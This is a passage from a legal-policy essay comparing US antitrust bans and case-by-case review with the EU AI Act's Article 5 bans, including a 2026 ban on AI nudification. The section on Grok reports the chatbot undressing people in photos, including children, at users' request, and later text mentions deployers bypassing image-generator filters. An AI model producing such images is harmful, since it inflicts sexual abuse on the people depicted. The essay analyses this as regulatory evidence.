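Intermediate rules give lawyers another issue to argue about. In *California Dental*, the FTC treated the limits on discount advertising as illegal per se and, in the alternative, as illegal after a quick look. The appeals court accepted only the quick look, and the Supreme Court required a less abbreviated review. By then the case had largely become an argument about how much analysis was enough, and the majority compared the length of Breyer's analysis, 14 pages, with the appeals court's 8.

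Choosing a test can also require the research that a shortcut is meant to avoid. Syfert's *California Dental Ass'n v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, a page on a case-law site, quotes a 2023 appeals court decision in a case against a mushroom growers' cooperative. A quick look is unsuitable if the court does not know the market well enough, so a judge has to know something about the market before choosing a quick look. Easterbrook similarly complained that the per se rule had become more expensive to apply as courts refined its boundaries.

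In *Actavis*, the Supreme Court treated the methods as a continuous range, endorsing a "sliding scale" on which the proof a court demands varies with the circumstances. This gives lawyers less reason to fight over labels, but makes it harder for firms to predict what they will have to prove. Legislators can do better by assigning a test to each category in advance, as the EU's high-risk list does, though some disputes about the boundaries will remain. With 40 harmful tools in 100, a presumption of illegality saves €500 per tool compared with neutral review. If half the cases involve a €400 argument about which test applies, those arguments cost an average of €200 per tool, so the presumption is still worth having.

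Another objection is that rebuttal favors whoever holds the data. A vendor can test its software on many sets of applicants and submit only the best result. If a biased tool has a 10 per cent chance of passing any one test, it has a 65 per cent chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A small vendor with fair software may not be able to afford even one good test.

But the party that holds the data has an even greater advantage when the complainant bears the burden, because it can win by withholding the data. If employers alone hold the evidence that would settle half the cases in the earlier example with 40 harmful tools, those with fair tools reveal it and those with biased tools do not. Neutral review then stops none of the harmful tools and loses 450. A presumption of illegality still loses only 200, because withholding evidence no longer helps employers. Even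 if the vendors behind the 20 provably biased tools run ten tests each and 13 of them find a test their tool passes, the presumption's loss rises only to 330.

A regulator can reduce this kind of selection by choosing the test data itself, or by requiring vendors to register a test before they run it. It can also pay for tests of small vendors' products. The majority in *California Dental* recognised that only the dental association had an incentive to produce evidence of its rules' benefits, but used this to criticise the lower court for shifting the burden too easily. That incentive could equally be a reason to put the burden on the association.

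A presumption is rebuttable in practice only if the law defines what the company has to prove. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, report that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible. They also note that stopping a tool may return the decision to people with their own biases, so a regulator has to decide whether software must be fair by some fixed measure or only fairer than the recruiters it replaces. Kaminski warns that risk regulation can disguise such policy decisions as technical ones. If nobody makes the choice in advance, a vendor can pick whichever definition its software satisfies.

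## How antitrust moved practices between ban and review

During the twentieth century the US Supreme Court banned minimum resale prices, maximum resale prices and exclusive dealer territories, and later moved all three to case-by-case review. It also narrowed its bans on tying and boycotts. Price agreements between rival firms instead moved from a short period of review in the 1930s to a ban that still stands. The judges explained their reasoning each time, so readers can check what they knew when they changed the law.

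### Minimum resale prices

In a minimum resale price agreement, a shop promises a manufacturer not to sell its product below a set price. The Dr. Miles Medical Company had such agreements with 400 wholesalers and 25,000 retailers, and in 1911 the Supreme Court refused to enforce them. The Court relied on an old rule of property law that sellers usually cannot control what buyers do with their purchases. It also thought the agreements worked much like a price-fixing pact among the druggists.

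In 1911, the Supreme Court had no evidence about the effects of such agreements. When it overturned the ban in *Leegin Creative Leather Products, Inc. v. PSKS, Inc.* (2007), the majority noted that the 1911 opinion had relied on a treatise from 1628 and hardly discussed why a manufacturer would want minimum prices. A Harvard Law Review comment, *Leegin v. PSKS* (2007), also traces the ban to the property rule and not to economics.

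The ban on minimum resale prices had gaps. From 1919 a manufacturer could announce its prices and stop supplying any shop that undercut them, as long as it made no agreement with the shop. Some firms were so afraid of appearing to make such an agreement that they discussed prices with their dealers only through lawyers. From 1937 Congress also let each state legalise minimum prices. When Congress withdrew that permission in 1975, minimum prices were lawful in 36 states and unlawful in 14. The Justice Department compared the two groups and told Congress that minimum prices had made goods 19 to 27 per cent more expensive.

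The case that ended the ban concerned Brighton, a brand of women's accessories made by Leegin. In 2002 Kay's Kloset, a Texas shop that had once earned 40 to 50 per cent of its profits from Brighton, marked the whole line down by 20 per cent, and Leegin stopped supplying it. At the trial Leegin wanted an economist to explain the benefits of its pricing policy, but the judge excluded the testimony because benefits are irrelevant under a ban. The jury awarded the shop $1.2 million, and the court tripled that and added legal costs, bringing the total to almost $4 million.

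The Supreme Court reversed this by five votes to four. The majority argued mainly that minimum prices prevent free riding. Without them, a customer can get advice from trained staff in one shop and then buy from a discounter that employs none, so the first shop eventually stops paying for the staff. Minimum prices can also persuade shops to take a chance on an unknown brand. The majority accepted that cartels of manufacturers or retailers could use them too. It told courts to look at how many manufacturers in an industry set minimum prices, whether retailers had asked for them, and whether anyone involved had market power.

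The majority conceded that the empirical evidence was limited. It relied mostly on two studies, which *Why the New Evidence on Minimum Resale Price Maintenance Does Not Justify* (Lambert and Sykuta, 2013) describes in more detail. In 1983 Thomas Overstreet reviewed the cases the FTC had brought since 1965 and concluded that most involved markets where neither dealers nor manufacturers could have colluded. In 1991 Pauline Ippolito examined all 203 reported cases from 1975 to 1982 and found that only 13.1 per cent included an allegation of collusion between competitors.

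Justice Breyer, dissenting, pointed out that plaintiffs in those years had no need to allege collusion, because the minimum price was illegal anyway. This is a good objection to the exact figure, but even if collusion had been three times as common as the allegations, it would have occurred in about 39 per cent of cases, far from the "all or almost all" that a per se rule requires. Under this test, serious doubts were enough for the Court to favor review. State governments had argued for a different test in a brief posted online by NAAG (2020), the association of state attorneys general. They objected that Leegin had presented no empirical evidence that the higher prices benefited consumers or competition.

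When the shop's case went back to the lower courts, they dismissed it without a trial because the shop had not described a plausible market in which Leegin could harm competition. Under review, Leegin owed no damages for the same conduct that had cost it almost $4 million under the ban. Federal courts still apply the rule of reason, as *Ensuring System Wide Compliance with Price Promotions* (2026) confirms, although several states kept the ban under their own laws.

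### Maximum resale prices and dealer territories

The ban on maximum resale prices did not last as long. In *Albrecht* (1968), a newspaper took a delivery route away from a carrier who charged subscribers more than the advertised price. The Supreme Court made such price ceilings illegal per se. It feared that a manufacturer might set the ceiling too low for dealers to provide good service, or that the ceiling might become a fixed price.

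All nine justices voted to overturn the *Albrecht* ban in *Khan* (1997), a case about a petrol station. Low prices usually help consumers, and the Court thought the harms described in *Albrecht* were mostly speculative. It also cited the argument that the ban had led some suppliers to take over distribution, which eliminated the independent dealers it was meant to protect. The justices relied on commentary and general business experience, not on a new measurement of prices.

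The Supreme Court moved exclusive dealer territories from case-by-case review to a ban and back within 14 years. In *White Motor* (1963), the government asked the Court to condemn a truck manufacturer's exclusive territories without a trial. The Court refused because it knew too little about the effects of such arrangements, and it sent the case back for trial. The parties settled before the trial took place.

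Four years later, in *Schwinn*, the Court again relied on the old property rule and banned such territories anyway wherever the dealer had bought the goods. The facts gave little reason for alarm, since Schwinn's share of the American bicycle market had fallen from 22.5 per cent to 12.8 per cent in the decade to 1961. In *Sylvania* (1977) the Court returned to case-by-case review. It said that a ban must be based on "demonstrable economic effect" rather than a formal distinction about who owned the goods. Sylvania's share of television sales had risen from at most 2 per cent to about 5 per cent after it limited where its dealers could sell, which suggested the limits had helped a small firm compete.

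### Tying, boycotts and joint licences

The Court has never fully abandoned its ban on tying. In *International Salt* (1947) it condemned a company for leasing machines only to customers who also bought its salt. Later decisions required the seller to have some economic power, but the Court readily presumed it. In *Jefferson Parish* (1984) a hospital made surgical patients use one firm's anaesthetists. Seventy per cent of patients in the area went to other hospitals, and all nine justices ruled for the hospital. Five kept the per se rule, but only for sellers with proven market power, while the other four wanted to drop it.

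A plaintiff in a tying case therefore has to analyse the market before the ban applies, which brings back much of the work that a ban is meant to avoid. In *Microsoft* (2001) a federal appeals court went further and refused to apply the per se rule to software that a company builds into a platform such as Windows. The judges had never examined this kind of integration closely, and they thought it might have benefits that a ban would destroy. They sent the question of whether Microsoft had illegally tied its browser to Windows back for review, but the government dropped that claim a few months later, so, as in *White Motor*, nobody ever presented the evidence the judges had asked for.

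*Klor's* (1959) shows how far the ban on boycotts once reached. A small appliance shop in San Francisco accused a department store next door of persuading well-known manufacturers not to supply it. The defendants replied that customers could go to hundreds of other shops nearby. The Court considered this irrelevant, because a boycott was illegal even if the victim was too small to matter to the market.

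In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops had expelled a member without a hearing. The Court recognised that a cooperative needs membership rules and that expelling a member often doesn't harm competition. It limited the ban to cases where, for example, the group has market power or controls something its rivals need to compete. A boycott meant to raise prices is still illegal per se. The Court confirmed this in a 1990 case about lawyers in Washington who had refused to represent poor defendants until the city paid them more.

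The Court also allowed some joint pricing. In *BMI* (1979), the broadcaster CBS challenged the blanket licence, which lets a broadcaster play any song from a catalogue of millions for one fee. The composers had literally fixed a price together, and an appeals court had held the licence illegal per se. The Supreme Court disagreed, because no composer could have offered such a licence alone and negotiating separately over every song would have been very expensive. The appeals court then approved the licence under the rule of reason. But in 1982 the Supreme Court applied the per se rule to Arizona doctors who had agreed on maximum fees, finding that their agreement did not create a new product as the blanket licence had.

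### Price agreements between rivals

The main move from review to ban concerns ordinary price agreements. In *Trenton Potteries* (1927), the Court suggested that price-fixing was automatically unreasonable, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Vertical Restraints Evolution from Per Se to Rule of Reason Analysis* (2017). But in *Appalachian Coals* (1933), during the Depression, it let 137 coal producers sell through a joint agency. They mined about 12 per cent of the coal produced east of the Mississippi and well over half of that produced in their own region. The Court considered the desperate state of the industry, decided that the agency could not control the market price, and left the government free to return to court if this proved wrong.

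The Court was much stricter in *Socony-Vacuum* (1940). Large oil companies had agreed to buy surplus petrol from small refiners to keep it from pushing prices down. Much like the coal producers, they argued that they had only stopped ruinous competition. The Court upheld their criminal convictions and refused to ask whether the prices were reasonable, because a fair price can soon become unfair as conditions change and judges did not want to supervise prices indefinitely. The Court formally distinguished *Appalachian Coals* instead of overruling it, but hardly any defendant could rely on it afterwards.

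In October 2016 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that the Justice Department would prosecute wage-fixing (employers agreeing on what to pay staff) and no-poach agreements (employers promising not to hire each other's staff) as crimes, unless they were part of a legitimate joint project. The agencies already regarded such agreements as illegal per se, but they had brought only civil cases, including one against Apple, Google and other technology companies in 2010.

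The first trials went badly for the government. In April 2022 one jury acquitted the former owner of a Texas therapist staffing company of wage-fixing, although it convicted him of obstructing the investigation. Another jury acquitted the dialysis company DaVita and its former chief executive of no-poach conspiracies. In March 2023 a jury acquitted four home-care agency managers in Maine. A month later a judge in Connecticut acquitted six aerospace managers before their case reached the jury, because their agreement had so many exceptions that engineers could still change employers. But the government obtained a guilty plea from a nurse staffing company in October 2022, and in April 2025 it won its first jury conviction for wage-fixing, in a case against a Nevada home-care executive over nurses' wages.

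In the DaVita case, the judge told the jury to convict only if the defendants had meant to end meaningful competition for the employees, so prosecutors had to argue about purpose even though the charge was a per se offence. Jurors and judges may also require more before applying a ban when a violation can lead to prison.

### How long each classification lasted

| Practice | Earlier treatment | Years it lasted | Later treatment | Years to 2026 |
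|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum resale prices | Ban, 1911–2007 | 96 | Review | 19 |
| Maximum resale prices | Ban, 1968–1997 | 29 | Review | 29 |
| Dealer territories | Ban, 1967–1977 | 10 | Review | 49 |
| Tying | Broad ban, 1947–1984 | 37 | Ban only with proven market power | 42 |
| Tying within platform software | Same rule as other tying, 1984–2001 | 17 | Review, in one appeals court | 25 |
| Boycotts | Broad ban, 1959–1985 | 26 | Narrower ban, otherwise review | 41 |
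| Blanket music licences | No settled rule | – | Review | 47 |
| Joint selling by rivals | Review, 1933–1940 | 7 | Ban | 86 |
| Wage-fixing and no-poach | Civil ban, to 2016 | – | Criminal ban | 10 |

Most of the changes in the table are from ban towards review. The five broad bans that the Supreme Court later overturned or narrowed had lasted between 10 and 96 years, with a median of 29. The two periods of review that ended in a ban were shorter: four years for dealer territories, from *White Motor* to *Schwinn*, and seven for joint selling by rivals. These figures don't establish that courts correct mistaken permissions faster than mistaken bans, because they include only two periods of review and leave out mistakes that nobody has corrected yet. If the current review of dealer territories is a mistake, for example, it has already lasted 49 years.

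A ban can also keep evidence against it from being heard or gathered. While minimum resale prices were banned, economists' testimony about their benefits was irrelevant in every trial over them, including *Leegin*. Much of what economists know about these prices comes from the years when individual states could permit them, or from lawsuits over agreements firms made despite the ban.

From 1940 to 1968 the Supreme Court extended its bans to one practice after another, and from 1977 to 2007 it cut them back. If separate evidence about each practice had driven these changes, they should have been more mixed, with some practices moving towards a ban while others moved towards review.

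New judges explain part of the clustering. Four of the five justices in the *Socony-Vacuum* majority had joined the Court since 1937. Of the five justices who voted for the ban in *Schwinn* in 1967, only William Brennan was still on the Court in 1977. He and Potter Stewart both voted as they had in 1967, Brennan for the ban and Stewart against it.

The other decisions fit this explanation less well. *Khan* was unanimous, although presidents of both parties had appointed the justices. John Paul Stevens voted for review in *Sylvania* and against it in *Leegin*. Samuel Alito's arrival in 2006 may not explain the five-to-four result in *Leegin*, because he replaced Sandra Day O'Connor, who might well have voted as he did. She had written the opinion in *Khan* and had wanted to drop the per se rule in *Jefferson Parish*.

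### Prices and sales after *Leegin*

Breyer predicted that *Leegin* would raise retail prices. If minimum prices again covered a tenth of consumer purchases, about $300 billion a year, and raised prices as much as the Justice Department found in the 1970s, an average family of four would pay roughly $750 to $1,000 more each year. The majority thought such an increase unlikely. Even when most states allowed minimum prices, no more than 1 per cent of manufacturers used them in any year, and one textbook the majority cited described the effects of the 1975 repeal as mostly imperceptible.

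Minimum prices seem to have become more common after 2007. Gundlach, Manning and Cannon (2014), in *Resale Price Maintenance*, collect press reports of their use for televisions, power tools, pushchairs, handbags and many other goods. Brunell (2009), in *Bye Bye Bargain?*, told a congressional committee that their use appeared to have grown but that state bans made companies cautious.

Some of the reports may describe minimum advertised prices rather than minimum resale prices. The Wall Street Journal wrote of minimums "for advertising or sales", and a shop with a minimum advertised price can still sell for less. Asmat, Kramer and Yang (2026), in *Price Discrimination under Minimum Advertised Price Restriction*, studied hard disks that Seagate sold through American online shops and found that actual prices were often below the advertised minimum. Anyone who counts both together will overestimate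 the effect of *Leegin*.

The main test of that effect is a 2013 study by the economists Alexander MacKay and David Aron Smith, who used the state bans as a natural experiment, comparing states that kept the per se rule with states likely to follow *Leegin*. They used data from the market research company Nielsen to measure how prices and quantities changed in each of 1,083 narrow product categories, such as frozen broccoli, between the first half of 2007, just before the decision, and the second half of 2009. If *Leegin* had no effect, the changes should have been about the same in both groups of states.

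| Statistically significant difference | Share of categories | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Prices rose more in states with review | 15% | 162 |
| Prices rose more in states with a ban | 6.9% | 75 |
| Quantity fell in states with review relative to states with a ban | 14.7% | 159 |
| Quantity rose in states with review relative to states with a ban | 3% | 32 |

MacKay and Smith concluded that the harm to consumers from reviewing minimum prices case by case seemed to outweigh the benefits. They attributed the harm to the more permissive law rather than to particular agreements, because they had no data on which products had minimum prices.

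Lambert and Sykuta, who favor full review, object that a harmful minimum price should raise a product's price and reduce its sales at the same time. Only 17 of the 1,083 categories showed both effects, fewer than the roughly 24 expected by coincidence if the price rises and the falls in quantity were unrelated (0.15 × 0.147 × 1,083). However, shifts in local demand could hide some genuine cases, since they push prices and sales in the same direction.

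Lambert and Sykuta also point out that the data covered only about 30 per cent of household consumption, mostly groceries, other household goods and small appliances. Shoppers don't need a demonstration before buying groceries. The study left out large appliances and complicated electronics, for which free riding is a more serious problem and minimum prices are more likely to be useful. It therefore provides little evidence about the kind of product the majority in *Leegin* had in mind.

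Something other than *Leegin* was probably making prices diverge between the two groups of states. In 6.9 per cent of categories, prices rose significantly more in the states with a ban, which *Leegin* can hardly explain. At the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance, chance alone would produce that result in about 2.5 per cent of categories. The period also includes the financial crisis of 2008, which hit some states much harder than others. But manufacturers that wanted one price policy for the whole country may have avoided minimum prices everywhere because of the state bans, in which case a comparison between states would underestimate the effect of *Leegin*.

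Better data on prices and sales would still not settle whether consumers gained. In *Challenges for Empirical Research on RPM* (2017), MacKay and Smith show that when minimum prices can also increase demand, a change in sales does not reveal the effect on welfare. Suppose 100 people would buy a camera for €200. A minimum price of €210 pays for demonstrations that persuade another 20 people to buy, and they value the camera at an average of €15 more than they pay. Sales rise by a fifth and the new customers gain €300. But the first 100, who did not need the demonstrations, pay €1,000 more, so consumers as a group lose €700.

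Researchers rarely see the contracts either, according to Analysis Group's *Challenges for Empirical Research on RPM* (2017), so they may not know whether a market has minimum prices. Studies of particular markets give mixed results. Ornstein and Hanssens (1987), in *Resale Price Maintenance*, found no support for the efficiency arguments in American sales of spirits, while Gilligan, in *The Competitive Effects of Resale Price Maintenance*, found that firms had used minimum prices both to support cartels and to make distribution more efficient. The evidence gives a legislator some reason to think *Leegin* raised certain prices, but no reliable estimate of how much or of who gained. It also does not support the claim that nearly all minimum prices are harmful, which the Court's own test would require for a federal ban.

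### Learning or a change of ideology

Supporters of the move to review describe it as learning. In a 2014 speech, *The Economics of Resale Price Maintenance & Implications for Competition Law*, FTC commissioner Wright attributes the changes since 1977 to new economic research and a growing focus on consumer welfare. Before the 1960s, economists had few explanations of why a manufacturer would limit competition among its own dealers, so judges suspected a cartel. Once economists had free riding as another explanation, the same reasoning applied to territories, minimum prices and maximum prices, which could explain why the changes came close together.

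The continued ban on price-fixing also supports this reading. Judges who simply disliked antitrust would have had little reason to keep the ban. Congress made price-fixing a felony in 1974 and raised the maximum prison sentence to ten years in 2004, while courts were relaxing the rules for manufacturers and dealers. Competing sellers who fix prices have no dealers' services to protect, so courts had no reason under the new theory to excuse them.

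But courts often banned a practice before they had reviewed many cases of it, whereas Manne recommends the reverse order. Manne quotes Justice Thurgood Marshall, who wrote in *Topco* (1972) that courts classify practices as per se violations "only after considerable experience". In the same opinion, Marshall banned an arrangement in which small supermarket chains divided up territories for their own-label brand, although their market share averaged only about 6 per cent. Courts also had little experience of the practices they banned in *Dr. Miles* and *Schwinn*. Price-fixing comes closest to Manne's account. Courts had been deciding cartel cases for more than 40 years before the ban in *Socony-Vacuum*, which has lasted.

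Critics think the judges' general attitude to antitrust changed more than their knowledge did. Breyer wrote in his dissent that the majority's arguments weren't really new, since the Justice Department and the FTC had discussed virtually all of them in 1975, when they urged Congress to let the ban apply everywhere. By 2007 both agencies wanted the ban to end. Congress had forbidden them in the mid-1980s to spend money arguing against it, which suggests that official opinion had begun to change well before Ippolito's 1991 study.

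Economists also disagreed. Competition Policy International's *Judicial Review Vertical Restraints and Loyalty Rebates* (2005) introduces an exchange in which FTC economists found little evidence that agreements between manufacturers and dealers shut out competitors. F. M. Scherer and Ralph Winter, two leading specialists, disagreed to varying degrees. The *Leegin* majority itself cited a textbook by Scherer that described the benefits and costs of minimum prices as probably close to even.

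Woodcock offers a third explanation, that the Supreme Court chose review as a compromise between the Chicago School, which feared wrongful convictions, and its "Post-Chicago" critics, who feared wrongful acquittals. This fits *Actavis*, where the Court rejected both sides' demands, better than *Leegin*, where the majority largely accepted the Chicago argument.

Post-Chicago economics had by then been a standard part of graduate courses for decades. In *Overshot the Mark?*, Wright (2009) asks why it had so little success in court if it was better than the older theories, and argues that it did not explain the evidence better. Critics could answer that judges may prefer a theory because it is simple or suits their politics. Judges would have favored the older theories in either case, so their rulings can't show which explanation is right.

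Comparing countries is more informative. Authorities elsewhere can read the same research, but according to Wright's speech, in 2014 the EU still had a heavy presumption against minimum prices and Taiwan banned them outright. In China, the courts used something like the rule of reason while the main regulator came close to a ban. Some American states adopted a ban in response to *Leegin*. The research evidently wasn't strong enough to settle the matter for people who already disagreed about which error is worse.

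The rules probably changed mainly because new judges were ready to accept a new theory, and less because of measurements. In *Sylvania* and *Khan* the Court relied mainly on economic reasoning. In *Leegin* it had two studies of old cases, but Breyer seriously weakened one of them. The Court still learned something, since the free-riding argument showed a real benefit that the judges of 1911 had not considered, but this is different from learning by experience how often a practice does harm.

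If courts do learn from theory, they should also respond when it supports more enforcement. *Exclusionary Minimum Resale Price Maintenance* (Asker and Bar-Isaac, 2010) presents a theory of harm that the studies by Overstreet and Ippolito had not tested. An established manufacturer can use a minimum price to guarantee retailers a good profit, which they would lose if a new manufacturer entered and competition drove prices down. The retailers therefore have a reason not to stock the newcomer's product, even without a cartel. The majority in *Leegin* had mentioned a similar danger, so a court could consider the theory under the rule of reason without restoring the ban.

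The majority had also expected courts to learn from later cases and develop presumptions that would make review fairer and more efficient. The American Antitrust Institute (2007) warned the Senate that businesses would instead face more uncertainty and higher legal costs. Eleven years after the decision, *Weighing the Procompetitive and Anticompetitive Effects of RPM* (Walden and Demperio, 2018) found that the case law still offered little guidance on how to apply the rule of reason to minimum prices.

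## How AI practices have been banned, reviewed and reclassified

Legislatures rather than courts have made most of the changes between banning AI practices and reviewing them case by case. The European Union bans a long list of practices in Article 5 of the AI Act and has so far only added to it. American states, cities and the FTC have adopted restrictions and then loosened or withdrawn several of them within two years.

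### The eight original bans

The eight bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act began to apply on 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which run to about 135 pages. The number of pages on each ban roughly indicates how much interpretation it needs.

| Banned practice | What the ban leaves out | Pages of guidance |
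|---|---|---|
| Manipulating people, or exploiting their age, disability or poverty (two bans) | Cases where significant harm is neither present nor likely | 32 |
| Social scoring | Treatment that is justified, proportionate and based on related data | 14 |
| Predicting from profiling or personality alone that a person will commit a crime | Support for a human assessment based on verifiable facts | 13 |
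| Building face recognition databases by untargeted scraping | No exceptions | 3 |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses | 10 |
| Using biometric data to infer race, beliefs, sexual orientation and similar traits | Labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired data | 5 |
| Identifying people in public in real time for law enforcement, for instance by their faces | Searches for certain victims and suspects, and prevention of serious threats | 40 |

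The ban on scraping faces comes closest to a per se rule. An inspector has to show that software collected faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras for a face recognition database. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, the ban applies even if the scraper respected websites' opt-outs, and people who post their own photos have not agreed to appear in such a database by doing so.

Most of the longer chapters deal with bans that require a judgement about effects or fairness. A welfare agency that uses claimants' skin colour to estimate the risk of fraud is a clear case of social scoring, while credit scoring normally stays legal as high-risk AI. For cases in between, an official has to decide whether the treatment was out of proportion to the person's behaviour, a test that lawyers call a standard. The ban on crime prediction has firmer limits because it does not cover predictions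 about places, companies or administrative offences.

The ban on real-time identification works more like a licensing system. Police may use an exception only if their country has passed a law allowing it; otherwise the ban is complete. They must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and normally get permission for each use beforehand from a court or an independent authority. Much of the Commission's guidance on this ban describes that procedure.

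The guidelines also cover products with many uses. The European Commission expects a company that sells a general chatbot to take "effective and verifiable measures" against foreseeable misuse, as far as these are feasible and proportionate, even though the company does not control what its customers do with it. The Commission expects less when legality depends on a context the company cannot see. For example, the maker of a general emotion recognition tool may not know that a customer has installed it in an office. The maker can forbid this in its terms of use, and should act if it learns of a violation. The Commission thus read something close to a duty of care into the bans 17 months before the legislature wrote one into Article 5.

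The EU developed these categories through legislation, not by deciding cases. The ban on inferring emotions at work was added to the Act during the negotiations. It was not in the Commission's 2021 proposal, as Global Workplace Law and Policy's *The prohibition of AI emotion recognition technologies in the workplace* (2025) points out.

### A yearly review that looks for gaps

The European Commission must consider every year whether the list of bans needs changing. It published its first assessment, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, in May 2026. The Commission considers a change if a practice outside the list undermines fundamental rights or EU values and other EU laws do not already address the problem.

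Both conditions are reasons for adding a ban. The Commission set no test for removing a ban that stops mostly harmless uses, and changing a ban takes a new law. But the Commission can itself delete an entry from the Act's list of high-risk systems if the use no longer poses a high risk and people would stay as well protected.

In May 2025, most of the member states at a meeting on the bans saw no need to amend them, and nine confirmed this in writing. They said they had too little practical experience to judge. The Commission also received 547 responses to a public consultation. Just over a tenth proposed further bans, and most respondents did not ask for any existing bans to be removed.

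The Commission's other evidence was a database of AI incidents, drawn mostly from media coverage and run by the Organisation for Economic Cooperation and Development (OECD). It contained 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025. Almost half fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws. About 30 per cent warranted closer examination, and roughly two thirds of those (about 760) involved practices that were banned or might deserve a ban.

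An incident database can reveal a harmful practice that the law has missed, but not what share of the practice's uses are harmful, because nobody reports the uses that go well. If it contained 50 incidents involving mood scores, those could be 50 of 60 uses or 50 of 50,000. The error-cost calculation would favor a ban in the first case and very probably permission in the second.

Several respondents wanted the Commission to ban emotion recognition in sensitive areas such as migration. The Commission declined for the time being because it had no empirical evidence that the rules for high-risk AI gave too little protection. Those rules did not yet apply, so such evidence could not yet exist.

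The review did find one gap. The database contained many cases of AI systems making sexual images of real people, including children. The Commission concluded that the existing ban on manipulation did not cover these systems, because they do not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The bans took effect 18 months before the Act's rules on enforcing them. On 2 August 2026, three sets of authorities became responsible for enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor handles the EU's own institutions, and national authorities handle the rest.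 Many countries were late in naming their authorities. In March 2026, the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 member states, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported.

Besides imposing fines, national authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, generally within 15 working days, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). An employee whose mood the system scores would probably benefit more from its quick withdrawal than from a large fine two years later.

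No authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 5 by early December 2026, though Denmark had completed its first inspections for banned practices. The incidents at AI laboratories that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes as the Act's first enforcement test probably have more to do with the rules for general-purpose models than with Article 5. Four months is too short to learn much from the lack of fines. As with New York City's hiring law, it could mean that companies have obeyed or that hardly anyone has checked.

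### From Grok to a new ban

Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok often did so. Most of the victims were women, and some were children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

Regulators first used case-by-case review. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation in January 2026, and the European Commission opened one that month under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) cites the Commission's investigation as an example of using other EU digital laws against the risks of generative AI. Such an investigation examines whether one platform properly assessed and reduced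 its risks, but does not stop other companies from selling a similar tool.

In February 2026, while the EU was amending the AI Act mainly to postpone the high-risk rules, Spain proposed adding a ban to the package. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) records how other governments reacted. Ireland was in favor but wanted careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences. Belgium supported the aim but did not want the ban to delay the package. Slovenia warned against duplicating existing law. Finland opposed adding new bans at that stage because businesses needed to know well before August which rules would apply to them.

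Negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May, according to *Comissão Europeia publica relatório anual sobre a revisão das proibições*, a notice on the Portuguese government's digital portal. The Commission sent its yearly review to the Council 13 days later, so it identified the gap through the formal procedure for updating the list only after politicians had agreed to close it. Parliament and Council adopted the law on 8 July, and the ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The process took about 11 months from the Commission's investigation of Grok.

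The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains the ban in its recitals, which do not mention Grok. They describe intimate images made without consent as sexual violence, directed especially at women, and say that AI enables such abuse "at scale". They add that sexual material showing children, even if wholly synthetic, risks making sexual violence against them seem normal. The recitals acknowledge that the ban restricts free expression and business, and defend it as closely tailored, but they do not estimate its costs and benefits. Few people would ask for an estimate here, since an intimate image made without the person's consent has almost no legitimate use to weigh against the harm.

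### A ban that contains a test of reasonable care

The Regulation adds two points to Article 5, and the Commission counts them together as one banned practice. One covers AI systems that make or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material, for which consent is no defence. National law can still allow such material where someone has a right to produce it, for example police gathering evidence or testers checking a system's safeguards.

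Many tools could produce such images, so the law treats providers differently according to what they built. Selling a system intended to make the forbidden material is illegal, whatever safeguards it has. An inspector needs little further evidence against an app that advertises undressing people in photographs and does not ask for their consent.

A general image generator breaks the ban only if two further conditions are met. First, making the forbidden material must be a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that takes no significant technical modification. Second, the provider must have failed to put in place "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent this and correct misuse that it observes or hears about. The recitals list possible measures, including removing sexual images from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and letting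 victims report abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

Suppose testers send an image generator 1,000 requests to undress a real person, and its filters stop 990. At that rate, 500,000 such requests a month would produce 5,000 images. The law does not specify whether a failure rate of 1 per cent is low enough. If the best rival filters miss only one request in 1,000, the provider will have trouble calling its own adequate. A year earlier, when the best filters perhaps missed one in 50, the same product would probably have passed. Officials therefore need technical evidence about the product and its rivals, much as they do in case-by-case review.

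Officials judge how carefully the provider tried to prevent the images, as a court would in a negligence case. They do not review everything a court would consider under the rule of reason, so the provider cannot argue that the pleasure its generator gives other users justifies the images. Officials probably still weigh some trade-offs, because the safeguards have to be reasonable for the particular system and the way the provider distributes it. A provider has fewer ways to correct misuse if anyone can download its model and run it privately than if it runs the model on its own website.

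This division makes sense because banning dedicated undressing apps blocks almost no harmless uses, while banning every image generator that could produce one forbidden image could block millions. Limiting the ban to dedicated apps would have been simpler, but it would not have covered Grok, which was a general chatbot.

The ban applies to people and firms that use such systems (deployers) if they set out to make the forbidden material, even by bypassing a lawful system's filters. It does not apply to deployers who produce such an image by accident or who make innocent pictures with a poorly protected generator. The Act's duties for deployers do not cover purely personal use, though the Commission's earlier guidelines do not count criminal activity as purely personal. In practice, victims may have to rely on criminal law against an individual who makes these images at home.

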